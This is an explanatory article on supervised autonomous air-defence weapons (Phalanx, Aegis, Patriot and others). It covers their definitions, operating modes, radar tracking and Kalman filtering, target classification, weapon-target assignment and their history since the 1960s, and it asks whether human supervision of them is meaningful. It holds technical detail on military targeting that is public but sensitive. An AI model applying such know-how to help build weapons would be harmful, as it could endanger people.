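# Supervised autonomous weapons that track several targets at once: their history since the 1980s and whether human supervision was meaningful

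## What is a supervised autonomous weapon, and which ones are in service?

The Phalanx is a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun that defends a warship at short range against missiles that get past its other defences. The US Navy first took it to sea in 1980, aboard USS *Coral Sea*. It has a manual mode and an automatic mode. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes how the automatic mode works. A search radar detects an incoming object at about ten miles. The software starts a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and identity, and gives it a priority. At five miles a second radar locks on. At about two miles, or at whatever range the software calculates is best, the gun opens fire and keeps firing until it has dealt with the threat. It then turns to the next threat or stops, and the radar continues searching.

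The crew can override the gun, but no step in this cycle requires their input, and they have little time to intervene. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers the eight miles between first detection and first shot in about 43 seconds. At twice the speed of sound, it takes about 19 seconds.

Weapons that work like this are called supervised autonomous weapons. Once switched on, they can select and fire at targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Warships, air defence batteries and some armoured vehicles have carried them since about 1980. Besides Phalanx, the best known are Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, a US Army missile battery; and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Most can deal with several incoming targets at once. People dispute whether the person watching any of these systems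 has what campaigners call meaningful human control or is merely present.

### The American definitions

There is no internationally agreed definition of a supervised autonomous weapon, but the American one comes closest to a standard. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found similar wording in texts from the United Nations, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The US Department of Defense called these weapons "human-supervised" in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive to the American armed forces, and "operator-supervised" in the 2023 directive of the same name that replaced it.

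| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | human-supervised autonomous weapon system | operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| What the weapon can do once activated | select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" |
| What the supervisor must be able to do | "intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | the same |
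| Who counts as an operator | a person who operates a weapon system | a person who operates a platform or a weapon system |
| What "target selection" means | the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | the "identification" of a target "for engagement" |

Dropping the word "human" changes little, since an operator is still a person. The new definition of target selection is more interesting because it replaces "determination" with "identification", which fits selection by a machine better. Neither change affects which weapons belong to the class.

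Both editions of the directive classify supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, instead equates the directive's autonomous weapons with weapons that no human can stop, and treats "human-supervised" weapons, the 2012 edition's term, as a separate category. The choice of definition affects whether autonomous weapons can be said to exist yet. Scharre and Horowitz write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today", but add in a footnote that the supervised defensive systems are a notable exception. Under the directive's definition, Phalanx in automatic mode has been an autonomous weapon since 1980.

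Under the directive's definition, an operator need only be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which can be well after the first shot. Scharre and Horowitz point out that engagements are so short that controllers may fail to prevent a wrong one and can then only prevent further ones. The directive's definition also does not mention monitoring the weapon's performance. Scharre and Horowitz include that ability in their own definition, and it is hard to see how an operator could use the power to intervene without it.

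### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon with a person "in the loop" holds fire until that person approves. One with a person "on the loop" fires unless that person stops it. One with everyone "out of the loop" fires, and nobody can stop it.

The directive calls an in-the-loop weapon "semi-autonomous", and its operator may approve targets in batches. The Department of Defense allows approval of a "specific target group", which the 2023 text explains as a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. An officer who approves four aircraft on a screen is therefore in the loop for all four, while an officer who sets the weapon to fire at anything that flies like an anti-ship missile is on the loop, even if only one missile comes.

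These terms describe a weapon's operating mode more than the weapon itself, since the same operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The 1999 version of Phalanx, Block 1B, has control stations where the crew can identify helicopters and small boats by eye before firing, so one gun may have its crew in the loop against a speedboat and on the loop against a missile. The Russian AK-630M, a comparable ship's gun, reportedly needs no supervision against air targets, but crews can aim it from optical posts when they fire at the shore. With Germany's MANTIS, a gun system that protects military bases, the main human decision comes early, when operators assess the air picture and decide whether to activate the system. It then works without them, although they can shut it down quickly if it picks the wrong target.

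Ignoring modes causes much confusion. Watts and Bode collected descriptions of Iron Dome that contradict each other. A US Defense Department report in 2020 described it as always having a "man in the loop", while other analysts called it fully autonomous. Early in its development, Israeli officials said they had designed it for both kinds of operation, so at least some of this disagreement is probably about settings. Nobody can usefully say whether Iron Dome or Patriot is autonomous without knowing which mode the crew was using and under what rules of engagement (the orders that say when and at what a force may fire), and outsiders seldom know either. For its own approvals, the Department of Defense classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode, so one with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous, however cautiously its crews may use it.

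Loitering munitions are not supervised autonomous weapons, because no operator monitors each engagement or can halt it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one. Homing missiles are also excluded, because a person chooses the target before launch and the seeker only steers the missile to it.

### Tracking many targets and firing at many

A weapon that can track only one target at a time can still qualify as supervised under both editions of the directive. One that handles several targets must rank them and divide its shots among them, as well as decide whether to fire, and its supervisor has more targets to check. If six of the slower missiles described above came at a Phalanx together, a supervisor who wanted to check each one before the first shot would have about seven seconds for each. An attack with more simultaneous targets than the defence,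 or its operators, can handle one by one is a saturation attack, and US policy names such attacks among the situations that justify these weapons.

Published figures for "simultaneous targets" often fail to distinguish tracking from firing. Tracking depends mostly on the radar and its computers, while firing depends on how many missiles the battery can guide or where a gun can point. Systems can usually track far more targets than they can fire at. Patriot can reportedly track up to 100 targets but supply guidance data for only nine missiles, so it can engage even fewer targets if the crew fires two missiles at one of them. The Franco-Italian SAMP/T battery tracks 100 targets and engages ten, according to its maker. The naval version of Russia's Tor missile system detects 48 targets, tracks ten and engages four, according to published figures.

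A weapon with one gun can track several targets but fire at only one at a time, because the gun points in one direction. The Dutch Goalkeeper can reportedly track 30 targets and "prioritise" four, which must mean that it queues those four to be fired at in turn. The US Navy says the Aegis radar can detect and track over a hundred targets, but some press accounts wrongly say that Aegis can shoot down hundreds at a time.

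### The weapons in service

Close-in weapons are the last layer of a ship's or base's defence, with ranges of a few kilometres. Most are fast-firing guns, but SeaRAM keeps the radar of the Phalanx gun system and replaces the gun with eleven missiles. Area defence systems have longer ranges, from about 15 kilometres for Tor-M1 to a reported 400 for the longest-range missile of Russia's S-400. Ballistic missile defences such as Israel's Arrow and the American THAAD intercept missiles that arrive from high altitude. Some systems do both jobs. Patriot also intercepts short-range ballistic missiles, and Aegis defended against aircraft, ships and submarines for two decades before it gained a ballistic missile role in 2005. Active protection systems, the smallest of these weapons, are mounted on armoured vehicles and fire at incoming rockets and missiles.

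The table's entries come from Watts and Bode, except those for vehicle systems, which come from Scharre and Horowitz. "Maker" marks a claim by the manufacturer or, for Russian weapons, the state arms exporter. Most of the unmarked target numbers come from the trade press and reference websites, which may well repeat the makers' claims.

| Weapon | In service | Fires at | Tracks at once | Engages at once |
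|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Close-in** | | | | |
| Phalanx (US) | 1980 | anti-ship missiles, aircraft, helicopters, small fast boats | "processes" 6 | one after another |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | by 1988 | anti-ship missiles, aircraft, fast boats | 30 | queue of 4 |
| AK-630M (Russia) | 1979 | anti-ship missiles, aircraft, small craft, mines, troops ashore (maker) | no figure | no figure |
| SeaRAM (US) | 2008 | missiles, drones, helicopters (maker) | no figure | 2 in a 2016 test (maker) |
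| Type 730 (China) | 2003 | anti-ship missiles, aircraft | 48 (land version) | no figure |
| **Area defence** | | | | |
| Patriot (US) | 1985 | aircraft, drones, cruise and short-range ballistic missiles | 100 | guides 9 missiles |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | 2011 | rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds | no figure | "multiple threats" (maker) |
| S-400 (Russia) | 2007 | aircraft, drones, cruise and ballistic missiles | no figure | 36 |
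| Tor-M1 (Russia) | 1991 | aircraft, helicopters, drones, cruise missiles (maker) | 10 (maker) | 2; later Tor-M2E, 4 (maker) |
| **Ballistic missile defence** | | | | |
| Aegis (US) | 1983 | aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles since 2005 | over 100 (US Navy) | no firm figure |
| Arrow (Israel) | 2000 | ballistic missiles | no figure | 14 (Arrow 2) |
| THAAD (US) | 2009 | short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles | no figure | 2, nearly together (maker) |
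| **Vehicle protection** | | | | |
| Drozd (Soviet Union) | 1983 | rockets and missiles fired at the vehicle | no figure | no figure |
| Trophy (Israel) | 2007 | rockets and missiles fired at the vehicle | no figure | no figure |

Published service dates for these weapons need checking. Scharre and Horowitz list Patriot as a weapon of 2002, which cannot be its first year of service, because the US Army deployed it to Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War. They put Goalkeeper in the early 1990s, although the Royal Navy was using it from 1988. There is even less evidence about the weapons' operating modes. Watts and Bode found almost nothing on automation in the Type 730 and inferred from similar guns that it probably has an automatic mode. They warn that many capabilities are secret, and that published information is sometimes vague or contradictory because governments are sensitive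 about the word "autonomy".

According to Scharre and Horowitz, armed forces up to 2015 had used supervised autonomous weapons only to defend bases and vehicles with people in them. The weapons targeted objects, not people, and their controllers were close enough to disable them by hand. One possible exception was a South Korean sentry gun. Some reports said it could fire on people under supervision, while others said it needed a person's authorisation to fire. The AK-630M's exporter advertises it for use against troops in the open, but that use falls outside automatic mode if crews aim the gun at shore targets themselves.

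### How many states have them

The published counts measure different things. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with supervised autonomous weapons for defence. Their count covers only a handful of selected systems and includes countries that were still developing one. South Africa is on the list, for example, but its only entry in the paper's appendix is a vehicle system that the maker expected to deliver that year. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a much larger figure, at least 89 militaries, but this covers air defence systems of any kind. According to Bode and Watts's companion catalogue, at least sixty states had operated one or more of its 28 systems by February 2021. That is probably the best guide to how far the weapons in the table have spread, though the catalogue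 has little or no evidence of an automatic mode for several of the 28, and the count doesn't show how often crews switch such a mode on.

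## How does one weapon track many targets and choose which to shoot first?

*Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army manual for Patriot crews, lists six jobs for a battery: searching the air and tracking targets, identifying them, ranking them by priority, selecting and launching missiles, guiding the missiles, and evaluating the result. Other supervised autonomous weapons run much the same cycle, although a gun has nothing to guide after it fires. A battery facing six incoming missiles runs six of these cycles at once, each at a different stage. It also has to work out which radar return belongs to which target and how to divide its shots.

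### From a radar return to a track

A radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes (returns), many of which come from waves, hills or rain. *Track-While-Scan Concepts*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, explains how a processor filters out these unwanted returns. It divides the sky into small cells and records which cells produce a return. It may require several returns from neighbouring beams at the same range before it treats them as a possible track. If a return stays in one cell scan after scan, the processor marks that cell as clutter and ignores it. Clouds and chaff (metal strips that an attacker drops to mislead radars) move with the wind, so the processor also tests whether a return has the speed of a real target.

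When a return passes these tests, the computer opens a track file and draws a box, called an acquisition gate, around the return. The gate leaves room for the target to move before the next scan. In the textbook's example, it is 2,000 yards in range and ten degrees in bearing and elevation. If the next scan produces a return inside the gate, the computer can calculate the target's speed. It usually needs three or more scans to establish a valid track.

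Stricter tests produce fewer false tracks but take longer, and a sea-skimming missile leaves little time because it comes over the horizon at short range. The range at which tracking starts also depends on the weather. *Radar Development for Air and Missile Defense* (O'Haver, Barker and colleagues, 2018) describes US Navy tests in which Aegis radars tracked very similar low-flying targets. The range at which the radars established a firm track varied by more than a factor of two because layers of temperature and humidity in the air bend radar waves. In the Arabian Gulf, such layers can carry the beam to distant land in every direction, which adds clutter.

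### One radar, many targets

Older fire-control radars followed one target each. A motor kept the antenna pointed at the target, so the radar could not search at the same time, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Systems* explains. A ship needed a search radar to find targets and a separate tracking radar for every target it engaged at once. Phalanx still uses one radar to search and another to track.

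A track-while-scan radar keeps its antenna turning while a computer updates each track every time the beam passes the target. At 15 to 20 turns a minute, each track is updated every three or four seconds. People used to do this by hand. According to the textbook, a well-trained and rested operator could update at most six tracks about once every two seconds, and only for a short time.

Aegis and Patriot use phased-array radars, which steer the beam without moving the antenna. The antenna is a flat face of small transmitting elements, more than 4,000 of them on the Aegis radar. If all the elements transmit in step, the beam goes straight ahead. If each one transmits slightly out of step with its neighbour, the waves reinforce each other in a direction off to one side. For elements a distance d apart and a wavelength λ, the step needed to steer the beam by an angle θ is

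phase step = 2π × d × sin θ / λ

If a radar's elements are three centimetres apart and its wavelength is six centimetres, steering the beam 40 degrees off centre requires a phase difference of about two radians, or a third of a cycle, between neighbouring elements. The radar can change this difference, and so the beam's direction, within microseconds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Electronic Scanning and the Phased Array*.

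The computer therefore plans the radar's time as a series of short looks. *Radar System Analysis and Modeling*, an engineering textbook, describes the usual plan, in which the radar looks at existing tracks, takes extra looks to confirm new ones, and searches in whatever time remains. If each look takes two milliseconds, a hundred tracks with one look a second each would use a fifth of the radar's time. At ten looks a second each, they would need twice the time available, so the computer would have to save the frequent looks for the most threatening targets. The radar can also return to a new detection at once, without waiting for an antenna to rotate back to it.

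The Aegis radar searches, tracks and guides missiles by switching between these tasks very fast, which the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes as doing them "simultaneously". *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, points out that one transmitter feeds all four antenna faces on the first 40 Aegis destroyers, so the radar sends out at most one beam at a time.

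### Predicting where each target will be

Between looks, the computer has to estimate where each target has gone. Most current systems use a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to the more reliable of the two. For a target that moves along a line at constant speed, the prediction is

predicted position = old position + old speed × T

predicted speed = old speed

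where T is the time since the last look. When a new return arrives, the filter corrects both numbers by a share of the gap between the measured and the predicted position:

new position = predicted position + K × gap

new speed = predicted speed + L × gap

The shares depend on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. If P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the predicted position and R is the variance of the measurement, then K = P / (P + R). An uncertain prediction or a precise measurement moves K towards one, so the filter mostly follows the measurement. L = C / (P + R), where C is the covariance of the errors in predicted position and speed, a measure of how much they vary together.

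The filter also has to predict its own uncertainty. If the last look left a position variance P₀, a speed variance S₀ and a covariance C₀, then

P = P₀ + 2T × C₀ + T² × S₀ + Q

C = C₀ + T × S₀

where Q is an allowance for manoeuvres. The uncertainty in position grows between looks, because any error in speed carries the prediction further off with every second.

Suppose a missile is 12,000 metres away and closing at 300 metres a second, and the radar measures its range once a second. The filter predicts that the next range will be 11,700 metres. Let P₀ be 250, C₀ 100, S₀ 400 and Q 50, so that P is 900 and C is 500. The prediction has a typical error of 30 metres, the square root of P. The radar measures 11,740 metres with a typical error of 40 metres, so R is 1,600. K is 900/2,500, or 0.36, and the new range estimate is 11,700 + 0.36 × 40, or about 11,714 metres. L is 500/2,500, or 0.2, so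 the estimated closing speed falls by 0.2 × 40, or 8, to 292 metres a second. The typical error in range is now 24 metres, less than the error in either the prediction or the measurement.

The Navy textbook also describes an older filter of the same form, in which the designer fixes the shares in advance. This filter tracks targets poorly when they manoeuvre hard.

### Matching returns to tracks

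The filter only helps if the new return comes from the same target. To check this, the computer places a gate around each predicted position and considers only the returns inside it. A common test accepts a return if

gap² ≤ 9 × (P + R)

which means that the gap is at most three times its typical size. In the example above, the gate extends 150 metres on either side of the prediction, so a return 40 metres away passes easily. If the radar misses a look, P grows and the gate widens.

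If the gate is empty, the computer may try a larger one that allows for the sharpest turn the target could make. If that is empty too, the computer lets the track "coast", predicting the target's position without new measurements until it detects the target again or drops the track.

Two targets close together are harder to track, because one gate may contain two returns, or two gates may overlap on a single return. The textbook's rules assign a return to the gate with the nearest centre. When two targets cross, both tracks coast through the crossing, and the computer matches them to returns again once the gates have separated.

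Suppose a friendly and a hostile aircraft fly east almost side by side. The friendly one is 40 metres south of an east-west line and drifts north at 20 metres a second, while the hostile one is 40 metres north of the line and drifts south at the same speed. For the next three looks, one second apart, they are so close that the radar gets a single merged return. On the fourth look it gets two returns again, one 45 metres north of the line and one 35 metres south. For each of the two ways to match aircraft to returns, the computer adds up the squared gaps between the predicted positions and the returns. It picks the matching with the smaller total.

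| Predicted positions | Friend gets the northern return, hostile the southern | Friend gets the southern return, hostile the northern |
|---|---|---|
| Both tracks coasted: friend 40 m north, hostile 40 m south | 5² + 5² = 50 | 75² + 85² = 12,850 |
| The merged return pulled both tracks to the middle: friend 5 m south, hostile 5 m north | 50² + 40² = 4,100 | 30² + 40² = 2,500 |

If both tracks coasted, the computer chooses the first matching, which is correct. If it kept updating both tracks from the merged return, it may choose the second, which moves the label "friend" to the hostile aircraft. Coasting can also swap the labels. If the two pilots had come within 40 metres of each other and then turned back, at only about one g, the radar could have received exactly the same returns, and the coasting tracks would have swapped labels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page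 on tracking systems, a computer may exchange the identities of crossing tracks, and the operator must then correct the swap. Repeating the IFF question can expose a swap, provided that the friendly aircraft answers.

Sea Wolf, a short-range missile on British warships, worked against multiple attackers in the Falklands War of 1982 but had trouble when aircraft flew close together. On 12 May, HMS *Brilliant* destroyed two Argentine Skyhawks with it, and a third crashed while trying to evade, according to the official despatch in The Gazette. On 25 May, two Skyhawks flew at HMS *Broadsword*, very low and very close together. HMS Broadsword's *Report of Proceedings 20* (1982), which Captain W. R. Canning wrote a month later, describes how Sea Wolf acquired a single target at 6.5 miles, then registered two and lost track of both. The crew followed the standard drills but could not regain the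 track. One bomb passed between the masts, and another went through the flight deck without causing casualties.

*25th May 1982*, a page on the website of HMS *Coventry*, which accompanied *Broadsword* that day, adds that one jet crossed in front of the other to widen the distance between them, and that *Broadsword*'s radar contact then split. Canning does not mention a crossing. Both accounts agree that one contact became two, so the evidence for a problem with close spacing is stronger than the evidence for one with crossing. The page also says the designers had mostly had single missiles in mind. About a minute later Sea Wolf locked on to one of a second pair of aircraft, but *Coventry* turned across the line of fire, broke the lock, and was then bombed and sunk. The loss of the lock had nothing to do with matching returns to tracks.

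### Deciding what each track is

The system also has to classify each track. The Patriot manual lists six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. According to a US Army manual published by The Black Vault, the radar of THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system, sorts objects into ballistic missiles, "air breathing" threats such as aircraft, and others. It then tries to identify the type of missile.

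Classification relies on a few cues:

- **Speed and height.** A ballistic missile comes down fast and steeply, while many anti-ship missiles fly just above the sea.
- **Heading.** The computer can extend a track forward and calculate how close it will pass to the ship or base.
- **Radar signature.** The strength and pattern of the return give some idea of an object's size and shape, but both change with the angle from which the radar illuminates it.
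- **IFF.** A correct reply is good evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the aircraft may be civilian, or its equipment may be off, broken or set to the wrong code.

None of these cues shows directly what an object is. Watts and Bode quote a sales manager at Thales, which makes the French Crotale missile system, who said that radar shows something on a screen but "you don't know what it is". The manager was promoting an infrared camera that could tell an aircraft from a toy drone, but the point about radar is fair.

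Engineers and crews turn the cues into rules before the fighting starts. A simple rule might label a track as a hostile missile if it flies faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 50 metres, will pass within two kilometres of the ship, and does not answer IFF. Aegis crews load rules of this kind, which the Navy calls doctrine. Writing the rules in advance makes sense because nobody has time to argue about definitions during an attack. It also lets engineers test the rules against recorded flights and lets a commander check that they fit the rules of engagement.

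Engineers call such rules brittle because they can work well in the situations their designers expected and then fail abruptly in others. A friendly jet that returns low and fast with a broken transponder meets every condition of the rule above, while a slow drone full of explosives fails the first one. A stricter rule protects the jet but lets more missiles through. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. Bode and Watts list track classification among the known weaknesses that an operator needs to understand to have meaningful control.

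Patriot's identification setting, automatic or manual, is separate from its engagement setting, so a crew can let the computer label the tracks while keeping the decision to fire. A person is then in the loop for the shot, but may approve it because of a label that no person has checked.

Another approach is to use learned classifiers, which engineers train on many examples instead of writing each rule. They can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but may fail on objects unlike their examples. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, studied where AI could speed up air defence decisions, but they tested their ideas in simulations, not on a weapon in service. Thales said an upgrade of the Goalkeeper gun, which completed sea trials in 2018, included "new algorithms". These could be learned classifiers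 or just better hand-written rules.

### Ranking the threats and assigning the weapons

A defender usually wants to deal first with the target that will do the most damage soonest, so the ranking depends on when each target will arrive, what it is likely to hit and how sure the system is of its identity. The exact formulas in these weapons are mostly secret, but more public research exists on how people rank targets. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher studied how the US Navy assesses air threats, built a model from the results and used it to propose a better display for officers.

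For a weapon with a single gun, the ranking is also the firing order. A ship or battery with several launchers has to decide which of them should fire at which target, and the most dangerous target should not always get the best weapon. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, the task is to choose x so as to minimise

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning how much it matters to destroy it. The chance that weapon j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j fires at target i and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon fires at one target. The product is the chance that target i survives every shot at it, so the sum is the expected total value of the surviving targets.

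Suppose a ship has a missile and a gun, and three targets approach. Target A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 2. The missile has a 0.8 chance of destroying A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C. The gun's chances, in the same order, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. There are nine ways to assign the two weapons, and the table gives the surviving value for each.

| | Gun at A | Gun at B | Gun at C |
|---|---|---|---|
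| **Missile at A** | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| **Missile at B** | **6.8** | 13.44 | 12.6 |
| **Missile at C** | 9.2 | 15.0 | 16.08 |

The missile is better than the gun against every target, but its advantage is small against A and large against B. The best plan is therefore to fire the missile at B and the gun at A. A and B then each have a 0.3 chance of surviving, and nobody fires at C, so the surviving value is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 = 6.8. A computer that chose the most useful single shot first would fire the missile at A, because that removes 8 points. The best remaining use of the gun would then be a second shot at A, and the surviving value would be 8.6.

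A computer can check every plan when there are only nine, but ten weapons and twenty targets allow about ten trillion, and the chances change as the targets move. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) identifies the product in the formula as the main difficulty because it makes the problem nonlinear. It discusses ways to rewrite the product so that standard exact methods apply. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes a method that assigns weapons by the extra benefit each would bring and also counts the cost of using them. Such rules are fast, but the example shows that a simple version can miss the best plan.

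People choose the values Vᵢ, and these matter as much as the method of solution. If C were a small drone heading for a fuel store, a commander might give it more than 2 points, and the best plan could change. The basic formula also assumes that the classification is right. It counts the value of enemy targets that survive but not the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet labelled "hostile" is treated as another target to remove, however well the assignment problem is solved.

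### Firing and checking the result

In a Patriot battery, the control station sends the launcher timing and guidance instructions, and the launcher runs an automatic countdown. The radar picks up the missile after launch and steers it towards the target by radio. In the original version, the missile receives the target's radar reflections during the last part of the flight and sends its aiming errors to the ground, where the computer works out corrections. The radar must do all this while searching and tracking, which is one reason a battery can engage far fewer targets than it can track. Aegis missiles need a radar to illuminate the target only for a short time before impact, so one illuminator can serve several missiles in turn.

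The whole sequence can take only seconds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, Aegis can take less than ten seconds from first detection to the first movement of a missile, and ships with vertical launchers can fire again from the same launcher in less than two seconds. Goalkeeper reportedly reacts in five or six seconds. A supervisor who wants to stop a shot has to do so within that time, unless the crew has set the weapon to wait.

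After firing, the system checks whether the target is still a threat and may fire again if it is. Waiting for the result saves missiles but takes time, so a defender may fire two at once. In Patriot tests in March 2001 and March 2004, the first of two missiles hit a ballistic missile target and the second destroyed itself, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) accounts for this choice by modelling successive volleys, in which a later volley matters only if the earlier ones have missed.

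If two missiles each have a 0.7 chance of destroying a target, the target has a 0.09 chance of surviving both, provided the misses are independent. If both missiles follow the same false track, both will miss. If they follow a friendly aircraft mislabeled as hostile, the second missile makes its destruction more likely.

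## Why were these weapons built, and how have they changed since the 1980s?

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats in Port Said harbour sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles. The ship had a crew of 199, according to the Center for Israel Education. *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet*, a history by Aegis's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports four missiles and 47 dead. The reference website NavWeaps reports three missiles and places the attack in the Six-Day War, which had ended in June.

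Until then, fleets had prepared their air defences mainly for piloted aircraft. A missile was smaller and flew lower, and even a small country could field one. Bode and Watts quote an American assessment that the "reaction time, firepower, and operational availability" of existing defences did not match the threat. Human operators probably caused much of the delay in reacting. In the Second World War, gunners with the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight still tracked each aircraft by hand, while the sight calculated how far ahead of it to aim.

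Before 1967, computers had already taken over some of the work of tracking targets and matching weapons to them. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the change to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of Soviet atomic bombers. In the late 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which weapons could reach each target, and the operators then gave the order to fire. The US Navy began work on a smaller version for ships in 1956.

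The loss of *Eilat* sped up existing work on weapons to stop anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Union had started developing the AK-630M gun in 1963, and the US Navy had tested a version of Sea Sparrow, its first missile system for this purpose, eight months before the sinking. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, most warships soon received jammers and chaff as well, and Israel's successes against Styx missiles in the 1973 war were largely due to electronic warfare and the missile's limits.

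### The first automatic close-in weapons

Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021) explains that the US Navy chose an existing six-barreled gun because it urgently needed a last-ditch defense. The contractor added two radars and a computer to make Phalanx, and a prototype went aboard USS *King* in 1973. In trials on USS *Bigelow* in 1977, Phalanx detected small, missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming.

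Phalanx took over the gunner's job of correcting the aim. Its radar tracks both the stream of bullets and the target, and the computer moves the gun until the bullets meet the target. The computer also selects targets. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), it checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits. NavWeaps describes the second check more broadly, as whether the object could still manoeuvre to hit the ship. Phalanx does not recognise IFF replies, so a friendly aircraft that meets these criteria is a target unless the crew intervene.

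The crew no longer aimed the gun or chose its targets. They loaded the ammunition, could adjust the speed limits, and decided when to switch the gun to automatic. That last decision proved critical in 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit USS *Stark* while its Phalanx was in standby.

NavWeaps lists the later versions:

| Version | First deployed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 1980 | 3,000 rounds a minute from a 990-round magazine |
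| Block 1 | 1988 | 1,550-round magazine; changes drawn from tests that followed the Falklands War |
| Block 1A | 1990s | new computer and software for targets that dive or turn hard; 4,500 rounds a minute |
| Block 1B | 1999 | electro-optical sight; can also fire at surface targets |
| Land version | 2005 | self-destroying ammunition, for use against rockets and mortars |

Most of these changes made the gun better at the same task, but Block 1B gave the crew a sight they could use to judge targets.

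The first version of the French Crotale, Cactus, came out of a Franco-South African project of the 1960s, and South Africa received it in the early 1970s. Bode and Watts date Crotale's own service to 1978, by which time France had twenty. It was built to protect airfields and bases from fast, low-flying aircraft, so the sinking of *Eilat* probably had little influence on it. Watts and Bode write that the operator of the 1990 version has only a brief veto. But they quote a description in which the operator can override the computer's choice of sensor, which is not the same as stopping a shot.

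The Soviet navy accepted the AK-630M in 1979. One radar can direct two of these guns. The gun reportedly needs no supervision, but Watts and Bode also cite a source that puts a human supervisor in a command centre. Both could be true if the supervisor can intervene but doesn't have to. China later fielded a nearly identical gun, the H/PJ13, and developed its HQ-7 missile system by reverse-engineering Crotales it had received for evaluation in the 1970s. The technology spread, but this doesn't show whether the operating rules spread with it.

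### Aegis and the key that stops it

American engineers had been working towards Aegis since 1957. Their first attempt, Typhon, combined searching, tracking and fire control in one phased-array radar, but industry could not yet build it, and the Navy cancelled it after early tests. The head of the Navy asked for a replacement in 1963. Flanagan and Sweet's 1981 article, *AEGIS*, records that a Navy-led group had settled the basic design by 1965. The project then waited while the Army and Navy studied whether one system could serve both. They decided it could not, and the Army's half became Patriot.

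Two of the main design aims were to react quickly to low-flying threats and to have enough firepower to survive a saturation attack. Defense Media Network attributes the urgency of the Navy's decisions in the late 1960s to the sinking of *Eilat*. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, instead points to the failures of older missiles in live firings. Druggan's explanation of how the programme began fits the dates better, because the requirement came four years before the sinking.

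Aegis first deployed aboard USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, describes the system's automation as a way to reduce dependence on operators. Aegis can go from detection to launch without human input, but the Navy does not normally let it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes a deliberate break before firing. The crew write the firing rules so that the computer waits for a person, and a key-operated switch can disable the missile launchers.

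Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found two reasons for this caution. They saw the use of lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not trust the system enough to let it fire alone. They distrusted it partly because the radar can miss real objects or show false ones, and partly because it was hard to know how the many rules would interact. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

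Some of the supervisor's work on an Aegis ship has therefore moved to the period before a deployment, when the crew study the likely threats and write rules for them. They should revise these rules when the ship enters a new region. During an attack, someone normally still has to permit the shot.

### Patriot's automatic mode came from a nuclear defence system

The US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a year before the service date in Watts and Bode's catalogue. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, has worked on the system since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, the Hawk missile system, but its automatic mode was a much larger change.

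An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of that mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This is one person's recollection of a conversation, but it would explain much about how the mode works.

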